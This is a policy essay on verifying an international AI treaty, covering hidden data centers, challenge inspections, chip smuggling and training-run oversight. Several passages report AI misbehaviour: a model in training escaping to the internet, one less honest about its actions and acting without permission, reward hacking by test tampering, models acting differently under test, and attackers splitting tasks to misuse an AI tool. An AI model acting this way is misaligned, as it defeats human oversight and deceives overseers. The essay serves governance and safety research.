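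Even the largest clusters could be hard to find if a state took great trouble to hide them, for example by building underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. The best chance of detection would be during construction, because few companies make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Detection would be much harder afterward, though maintenance work might still reveal the site. A data center in a mine, with its own power supply and its digging disguised as ordinary mining, would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one.

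Electricity use can also reveal a hidden data center, since a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more power than it should. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting large power users such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants to check that they don't secretly house chips. Smaller clusters are harder to identify by their power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 H100s falls between those sizes. Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and large supermarkets also draw power around the clock, and from outside, a small data center's power use is indistinguishable from theirs.

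Power companies would also have to share their records, and a hostile government can forbid them to. It could also generate the electricity itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

Investigators can also track chip purchases. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for imports well above what a country's declared data centers need, and asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. A state could try to evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips, or by buying from smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Because even 100,000 chips would fill one of the largest clusters in the table, Scher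 and colleagues rate black-market monitoring as very useful for finding all but the very largest clusters.

### People who know about the site

A secret data center also needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers. For international checks, the MIRI paper rates whistleblowers as very useful for data centers of every size from 16 to 100,000 chips, and staff interviews as only somewhat useful. The ratings are nearly reversed for a government searching its own territory, presumably because its police can question anyone, while foreign inspectors depend more on people who come forward.

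Reporting a violation is dangerous for someone in a secret state program. Article X of the draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancel any secrecy contract that prevented them from reporting, and require countries to offer them asylum and safe travel. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no such protection. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but left it out, because governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

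Financial rewards could encourage people to report hidden programs. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program that pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million, but their government wanted the information. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could stop its employees from contacting anyone, and they suggest regular in-person interviews so that inspectors do not have to wait for employees to contact them.

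Baker and colleagues cannot say how well whistleblower programs or interviews would work. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A state can improve its chances of hiding a project by keeping it small and choosing loyal staff, which is easier with 1,000 chips than with 100,000.

Intelligence agencies can search without a country's permission. Their information has helped the IAEA, including in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The draft would not create an international spy service or oblige countries to search, but it would encourage them to share what they find. Baker and colleagues caution that spying is more hostile than inspection and that its results are harder for other countries to check. A government that reports a secret data center may not be able to reveal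 how it knows about it.

Arms control treaties have dealt with this by protecting some kinds of surveillance. The parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and sometimes not to conceal what the equipment is looking for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties. The MIRI draft would extend both to every country that joins, which no multilateral treaty in the database had done.

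### Challenge inspections

Satellite images and tips can only raise a suspicion, and inspectors have to enter the building to settle it. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, usually at another country's request. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the executive council would decide from the evidence whether to order one. The suspected country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, during which other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the requesting country and the suspected country would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

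Twenty visits are enough to follow up strong leads but not to search a large country, where thousands of buildings could each hold 1,000 chips. In the 24 hours, a state could hardly remove 1,000 H100s, which fill about 125 standard servers, unnoticed while observers were searching its trucks. But it could delete the logs and send the weights of a finished model over the network. The inspectors would then find the chips but might never learn what they had been used for.

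The bigger obstacle is that the council can order a challenge inspection only if every member agrees. If American intelligence found signs of 10,000 undeclared chips at a Chinese air base, China could block an inspection by voting no. The United States could do the same for a suspected site in Nevada. Smaller countries would have no vote on inspections of either power, but the two powers together could order an inspection anywhere else. The council also needs consensus to decide that a country has broken the treaty, so a suspected member could block that decision too.

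Scher and colleagues rely on other measures between the United States and China. Each would run an independent verification program and receive everything the technical body learns. A country with a concern could demand an explanation, which the other side would have to give within five days. If these steps failed, Article XII would allow a country with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Sanctions and other peaceful measures should normally come first. The council would review each action, but the country would not need its approval beforehand. A suspected council member could therefore block an inspection of a secret data center but would have no formal way to block an air strike on it.

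That arrangement is dangerous between two nuclear powers, and reversing the voting rule could reduce the danger. If an inspection went ahead unless every council member voted to stop it, the suspect could not block it alone. The United States and China might refuse to sign such a treaty, which is presumably why the draft gives them a veto. With that veto, inspections would mostly constrain other countries.

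Past treaties suggest that the vote is not the only problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that governments have tended not to use their right to a challenge inspection when a great power protects the violator. They propose automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern in computing use would lead to an inspection without any government making an accusation. This could work well at monitored sites and on national power grids. It would help less against a data center in a mine with its own generator, where there might be no data to set off the trigger.

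They also recommend a new international inspectorate. In the Uppsala data, countries inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral arrangements, while international organizations carried out the inspections in 47 percent of multilateral ones. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same data and found that international bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21 percent of all arrangements. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the data record which arrangements governments chose, not how well they worked. Still, a government may find an accusation easier to accept if the inspectors do not work for the accuser.

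Chennery and colleagues also found that international inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, while countries that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. A body searching for hidden clusters would need wide access. Checking who controls a drone's weapons requires close inspection, which rival armies might prefer to arrange between themselves.

Either kind of inspector would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

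### When inspection is not enough

Even good inspectors cannot prevent every crisis. Brundage, an AI policy researcher and co-author of the Baker paper, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while Iran was being bombed. He supports an AI version of the IAEA and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear material. But he observes that the bombing happened even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran. In his view, it might not have happened if the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had still been in force, so Iran's case is better evidence against relying on inspectors alone than against having them.

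Brundage calls part of the difficulty the "last mile". Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but could not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed on whether they had. He expects similar gaps with AI. Inspectors could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centers, but the top hundred would be much harder, and it may be very difficult to tell whether a company has switched off an important safety feature.

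Inspectors might also have very little time. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give other countries time to negotiate if it changed course. Brundage thinks that with AI, some dangerous changes might take only hours or even seconds, though others could take months, and nobody yet knows which. According to the table above, a prohibited run on 10,000 chips would take 28 hours. Even if the council approved a challenge inspection as soon as somebody noticed the run, inspectors would arrive just before it ended.

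RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines how this shortage of time affects deterrence. It uses game theory to model two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work. In the model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The states then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret.

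A much simpler sum than theirs shows why detection loses its force. Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the chance that its rival catches it, *c* the cost the rival can impose each month afterwards, and *m* the number of months left before AGI. Cheating does not pay as long as

*p* × *c* × *m* > *g*.

Suppose a state would gain 12 by cheating, and would face a punishment of 2 for each month left before AGI arrives if caught, with a one-half chance of being caught. With 24 months left, the expected punishment is 24, which exceeds the gain, so the state has good reason to comply. With six months left, it is only 6, so the state does better by cheating. With three months left, even certain detection would bring a punishment of only 6, too little to deter it. Sytsma and Moon conclude that only consequences that continue after AGI arrives might still deter a state this late, and they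 advise governments to prepare them early. For example, governments could share the benefits of AGI only with states that had kept the agreement.

The model also suggests that deterrence depends on why a state cheats. Fear of losing control and suffering the resulting catastrophe might partly deter a state even if nobody is watching, but only if its leaders believe in the danger. A state that simply wants to reach AGI first will be deterred only if it expects others to catch it. Finding hidden clusters is therefore most important for deterring states that cheat for advantage.

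This model shows what follows from its assumptions, not how governments will behave. Its most practical result is that a state without oversight of its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is holding back. A government with no list of its large data centers may honestly declare that there are no prohibited training runs and still have no evidence to offer. Its rival cannot tell whether it is ignorant or lying. The same problem could arise within a government if the ministry that signs the declarations has no right to enter the army's data centers.

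Sytsma and Moon recommend that governments register their computing power, license developers, audit facilities and collect incident reports before any agreement exists. They warn that two states that both prefer restraint may still fail to achieve it because one doubts that the other will ever allow checks. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so they suggest that its rival consider helping to pay for the oversight.

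## Access by prohibited actors

A *prohibited actor* is a listed state, company, group or person that the rules bar from getting AI chips, computing time or models. Most people who want AI for a forbidden purpose lack the chips, buildings and engineers that a secret state program would have, so they must get it from someone who has them. On the misuse premise, much of an inspecting body's work would be checking that suppliers turn prohibited actors away.

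Four routes lead to AI, and inspectors would visit a different organization for each.

| Route | Organization inspected | Artifacts examined |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Distributor or server maker | Sales and shipping records |
| Renting computing | Cloud provider, which rents out computing time | Customer identity records |
| Using a hosted model | Model provider, which runs the model and answers requests over the internet | Account logs |
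| Holding the weights | Developer | Security controls around the weights |

Someone must first decide which actors are prohibited. Most known cases come from US export enforcement. It restricts 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China would be unlikely to join a body that enforced the US list, so an international list would have to be narrower. It might begin with groups and people already under UN sanctions. The US cases are still useful evidence of how well the checks work.

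### Buying chips

Sellers rely on *customer checks*, often called "know your customer" checks. The seller asks who the buyer is, who owns the buyer, where the chips will go and what they will be used for. It compares the names with government lists and refuses a buyer whose answers are inconsistent. Sometimes the seller or a government inspector later visits the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be.

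In one case from March 2026, the checks seem to have worked. Prosecutors accuse three people of trying to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies, intending to send them to China. Export rules restricted the chips in 600 of the servers. According to The Daily Signal, the purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024, and Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro alerted the authorities. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, the buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it.

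Prosecutors made another, very different case public that month. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that two people at an American server maker, one of them a co-founder, worked with a broker to have a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. According to the charges, at least $510 million worth was diverted this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that sum would buy about 16,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours.

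The customer check had little chance of detecting the scheme because the buyer was a real company outside China, its papers named it as the final user, and insiders at the seller were helping it. Warehouse inspections should have exposed the scheme, but the defendants allegedly prepared for those too. When the server maker audited the warehouse in August 2025, thousands of non-working replicas were there in place of the missing machines. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, the broker and an associate used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and boxes.

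An inspector who checked serial numbers at random, as one might with a chip register, could have found every number in place. But replicas cannot compute, so switching on a few machines, or sending them the sort of puzzle Belfield proposes, would probably have exposed the fraud within minutes. Inspectors should therefore test some of the machines they count.

The alleged route also supports the case for an international body. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to another part of Southeast Asia, and finally to China. American investigators could demand the seller's records, but they needed foreign cooperation to inspect a warehouse abroad. An international inspectorate with rights in each country could follow a shipment along its whole route, provided the destination country also let it in.

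Enforcement is often slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in 2024 after the department's monitoring systems flagged possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges against the company. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors were still seeking information from Nvidia, as a witness and not a target, in early December.

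A "no sell" list may not stop sales to a listed company's affiliates. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed was listed. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. To settle the matter, an inspector would need the seller's records for every company in the group and any government approvals.

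American authorities count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The arrests have continued, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes that of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. These figures show that prosecutors are active, but not what share of the smuggling they catch.

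### Renting computing

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent time on someone else's. For years, American export rules largely allowed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips rose as a result in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centers could sell computing time to Chinese customers.

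BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing more than a set amount of computing to companies based in restricted countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold works out at

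12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

By the formula used earlier for diverted chips, 760 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than four years for 10²⁶. The American threshold would hinder a Chinese company trying to train one of the largest models, but it is far too high to enforce the MIRI draft's limits. It would also do little to stop a terrorist group that needs a few dozen chips to run or modify an existing model.

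A chip supplier must keep records showing that the data center it supplies checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Singapore firm with a parent in Hong Kong counts as a restricted customer. A customer anywhere can also count as restricted if it trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

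An inspector at a cloud provider would compare customer files with company registers, contracts and payments. If a trading firm with three employees rents 2,000 chips and an unrelated party pays the bill, the inspector has good reason to ask who is using them. But a patient actor can recruit a respectable owner and pay through that owner's bank. It might also split its order among providers. The threshold applies to one data center or to several that share work, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers would apparently stay below it. Only someone who could see all five customer files would notice, and competing providers do not share their files with one another.

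Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are also exempt. To apply this exemption honestly, a provider has to know what its customer is running, which is difficult for the same reasons that it is difficult to check how declared chips are used. Customer files can show who signed the contract, but not what the customer did with the chips.

Nobody can yet say how well the rule works. Data centers that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could compare these figures with customer files. If a data center reported few large customers but drew enough power for thousands of busy chips, its operator would need to explain the difference.

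### Using a hosted model

Someone who uses a hosted model needs no AI chips, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The customer opens an account and sends requests. This is the easiest way for a prohibited actor to use a very capable model, but it leaves the actor's instructions on the provider's computers.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

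Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An account normally shows a name, an email address and a means of payment, none of which proves citizenship. Even a passport check at sign-up would not have been enough, because many companies connect the model to their own software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of employees, contractors or customers. The provider may know that a request came from a particular bank without knowing who at the bank made it. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that controls would have to cover these connections too.

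The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Vetting a few hundred organizations is feasible, but a leading AI company could not sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship.

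The order also may not have kept much from anyone. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, a foreigner cut off from Fable 5 could have produced the same exploit with another model.

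Watching what customers do may work better than sorting them by nationality. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. It told the model that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and warned affected organizations.

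The evidence of this campaign was in the provider's logs, where investigators could piece the small tasks together and recognize an attack. Inspecting chips, shipments or data centers would not have uncovered it. Even with the logs, investigators could detect the campaign only after it had begun, and some of the break-ins succeeded. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for who was responsible. An international body with a right to read the relevant logs could have checked that claim, which would matter a great deal if one government were accusing another.

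Inspectors would need providers to keep logs long enough for an inspection to examine them. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and block attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it says the policy has real downsides with customers. About two months passed between the first signs of the espionage campaign and the public report. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, inspectors who arrived when the report came out would find only what the provider's own investigators had chosen to save.

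Customers have good reason to object to longer retention of logs, since their requests may contain medical records, unreleased products or legal advice. Foreign inspectors with free access to the logs could also use them to spy. Testing the provider's monitoring would be less intrusive. Inspectors could open accounts under invented company names, send a series of requests that resembles an attack, and see whether and how soon the provider notices. They would need real customers' logs only when investigating a particular incident.

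### Keeping the weights from thieves

A prohibited actor who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider. The provider then has no account to ban, and no one but the thief can read any logs. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Inspectors at a developer would therefore ask who can copy the weights, whether one employee can do it alone, where the developer stores checkpoints and backups, and whether an alarm sounds when someone starts to transfer a large file out.

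Limiting the speed of outgoing connections is one of the easier controls to inspect. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send out the two terabytes (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) of a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes. If the developer capped all outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to notice. Inspectors can measure that cap without seeing the weights. The cap wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive, so inspectors would also have to check the doors, the ports on the machines and the list of people with access. The same controls would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to outside machines.

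These checks can show that theft would be difficult, but not that it has never happened. Inspectors also have little law to enforce here. An American export rule of January 2025 placed a control on the weights of certain models, but the government never enforced it, and the BIS rule of November 2026 removed it.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Anyone can then download these *open weights*, run the model on their own or rented chips, and change it. Inspectors can examine the model and the developer's decision to release it before publication. Afterward, users no longer depend on a supplier that inspectors could examine. The developer can delete its own copy, but not the thousands on other people's computers.

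How long access checks keep a capability from prohibited actors therefore depends on how soon an open model has the same capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. If *L* is this lag and *t* is the time a determined actor needs to get around the checks, then

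delay = the shorter of *L* and *t*.

If an open model catches up with a closed one after four months, perfect checks on the closed model would delay prohibited actors by four months. If they got access after three weeks through smuggling, false accounts or theft, the checks would delay them by only three weeks, and making the checks perfect could add little more than three months. The lag is an average, however, so an open model may acquire a particular dangerous skill sooner or later than that.

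This is a short time compared with how long enforcement takes. Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years without announcing charges. In that time, at the rate Epoch estimates, open models could have caught up with the frontier of the day several times. Checks on chips and rented computing are still worthwhile, because anyone who downloads a model also needs machines to run it. A group with eight chips may be able to run one copy of a large model, while a state with 10,000 could run more than a thousand copies and attack many targets at once. After an open release, these checks limit the scale of misuse more than they limit access to the capability.

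Banning open releases would delay some actors much more than others. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused its AI work alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A country that can train its own models does not have to wait for an open release, but a criminal gang or terrorist group usually does. A ban could therefore keep a capability from such groups for years, if every country with a capable developer took part. A single developer that kept publishing its weights would undo most of the benefit.

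Supporters of access checks can reply that even a few months are valuable if defenders use them. Selected partners get Mythos 5 first for this reason, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers have an equally good tool. Each new closed model gives them another head start. This argument is fairly strong for software that its makers update every week. It is weaker for hospital equipment or power stations, whose owners may take years to install a repair, and weaker still for biological weapons, since hardly any country could develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in four months.

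The head start also depends on defenders having access while prohibited actors do not. In June, the order on Anthropic's models cut off the security teams along with everyone else for two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month head start.

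## Training runs

Access checks keep a model away from people who would misuse it. But if a company can lose control of its own model, the model can be dangerous even when no one else has access to it, possibly before training is finished. Inspectors would therefore want to examine a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

Inspectors cannot wait for the result of a training run because nobody can reliably predict what it will produce. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI knew the code, the data and the previous model,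 and had strong commercial reasons to avoid this outcome, but it discovered the problem only by testing the trained model. An inspector who had read the plans beforehand would probably not have foreseen it either.

A model can also cause trouble during the training run. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks and often uses real tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20, a model OpenAI was still training used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. As far as anyone has reported, the model did little with its access beyond querying a public chatbot, but an inspection timed for the model's release would have missed the episode.

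Existing rules mostly apply after training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets European and Californian requirements, covers models released to outsiders but only some of those used internally. For the most dangerous systems, those that reach "Critical" capability, the company's own policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

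Scher and colleagues give another reason to act early. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control every use of it as well as any further training.

### Asking permission to train

Article IV of the MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model), requires permission for other runs above 10²² and does not restrict smaller ones. The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the count by switching to less precise arithmetic.

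Before a run that needs permission, the government responsible must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff read this material under supervision, and a log records what they look at. They can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the start in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's *whitelist* of approved techniques. This check also supports the draft's limits on research, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden work.

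During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If it sees worrying abilities or behavior, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The developer may make small changes to the procedure only if the body approved them in advance.

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intent. A hospital that trained an oversized diagnostic model without authorization would be treated the same as a secret weapons laboratory. The hospital could get an exemption if it asked first, because the technical body may allow exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, some of them above 10²⁴ FLOP.

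Requiring two signatures could cause more trouble than the limits. An American company could not begin a mid-sized run without a Chinese inspector's consent, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. Either government could hold up a harmless run to help its own industry. Fear of retaliation might restrain both, but a French or Indian company would need both signatures, and its government would have no inspector to retaliate through.

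### What the artifacts reveal

Consider a company that applies to train a programming model with 20 billion weights on 2.5 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces into which developers cut text. A common rule of thumb for the first long computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

which gives 3 × 10²³ for this run. If the company's estimate is much lower, an inspector can ask why before any chip starts work. By the formula used earlier for diverted chips, 1,000 H100s would need three and a half days. If the company has reserved them for two weeks, it has time for 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the ban. The estimate is thus a useful check on the size of the run, but it shows nothing about what the model will learn.

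The training code shows the model's size and design, the training methods and, in reinforcement learning, what is rewarded. An inspector might notice that the code rewards the model whenever a piece of software passes its tests, without checking whether the model has tampered with the tests. Engineers call such cheating *reward hacking*. The code also describes how the weights will change during training, but it doesn't show what the final weights will be.

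Inspectors can learn from the training data what the company wants the model to be good at. A company training a programming model has little reason to include thousands of papers on making viruses more contagious. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 14,000 years to read 2.5 trillion tokens, so inspectors would have to search the data by machine and read samples.

Checkpoints are the only one of these artifacts that inspectors can test. Inspectors could compare a checkpoint from Monday with one from Thursday to see whether the model had suddenly become better at breaking into computers. They would learn only about the abilities they thought to test, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Checkpoints are also the most dangerous artifact to hand over, because each one is a working copy of the model. The draft forbids inspectors to carry data out of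 the building, yet lets the technical body request checkpoints. Unless the body tested them on site, it would collect copies of many of the world's newest models and become an attractive target for the thieves that access checks are meant to stop.

None of these artifacts shows how the finished model will act in untested situations. Approval to start a run can therefore mean that the run is of a permitted size and uses known methods, but not that the resulting model will be safe.

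Some developers already show similar material to outsiders. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can receive checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

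That is still far from what Article IV requires. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like that of its employees, but told its employees not to share *model architectures*, the internal designs of its models. Inspectors checking against a whitelist would need to see those designs. A company that will not show them to a friendly nonprofit will be much less willing to show them to inspectors from a rival power.

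Time also limits the power to pause. Since 10,000 H100s can finish a run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, inspectors may have only that long to get a checkpoint, test it and agree on an order. That might be enough to catch an ability that grows gradually, but it would not stop an escape. According to IT之家, OpenAI's emergency control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. For sudden dangers, an international body could do little more than check that such a control exists and test it.

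### Checking that the declared run took place

A company could submit clean code and data, train something else, and hand over a harmless model at the end. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of declared work into two tasks, establishing that the model came from the declared code and data and establishing that it has the properties the rules require. Inspectors need to do both, because a model tested without tracing its origin may be a decoy, and tracing alone doesn't show what the model can do.

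To trace the origin, inspectors can repeat stretches of the training between checkpoints, the method described earlier for exposing false reports of computing use. How much they must repeat depends on how much the company falsified. Suppose a run has 100 stretches and the company secretly added forbidden data in five. Each stretch begins from the checkpoint before it, so the other 95 will reproduce correctly. Inspectors who repeat ten stretches at random have about a 42 percent chance of hitting a false one. For a 95 percent chance, they must repeat 45. If the company falsified only one stretch, they must repeat 95 for the same chance. Inspectors can therefore expose a mostly invented run by repeating a few stretches, but may have to repeat much of the training to find a small insertion.

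The inspectors also need a data center for this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls for one that all parties trust not to leak the code and data, but describes this as "a tall order". It must be large enough to redo a useful share of the declared runs and secure enough to protect the secrets of every company that submits one.

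Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the technical methods they examined needed years of development, and they suggested that governments could often use physical access instead. For example, rather than waiting for chips that securely report their own location, a government could send people to count chips and install cameras. Similarly, if there is no trusted device to compare a chip's memory with the declared training program, an inspector can read the program on site. Temporary access to the code can also help inspectors learn the power patterns of different jobs, so that they can later recognize those jobs with less intrusion.

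The MIRI draft, which Scher also co-wrote, follows this approach by putting inspectors at the training site. Using on-site inspectors makes an early agreement technically possible but politically harder, because foreign inspectors have to see more in person when the equipment is less mature. The inspectors also need to know how to test a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that even secure access to the right model may not settle important questions about it, because the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

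Baker and colleagues caution that even if inspectors prove that a run stayed below a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set mark on a test, somebody must still show that the rule makes the world safer. This caution applies to all of Article IV.

### Requiring a safety case

On September 28, 2026, eight days after its model got onto the internet, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, said the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case.

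A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people, and defines a safety case by whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea earlier, holding that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. Anthropic says in its sketches of safety cases that one should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

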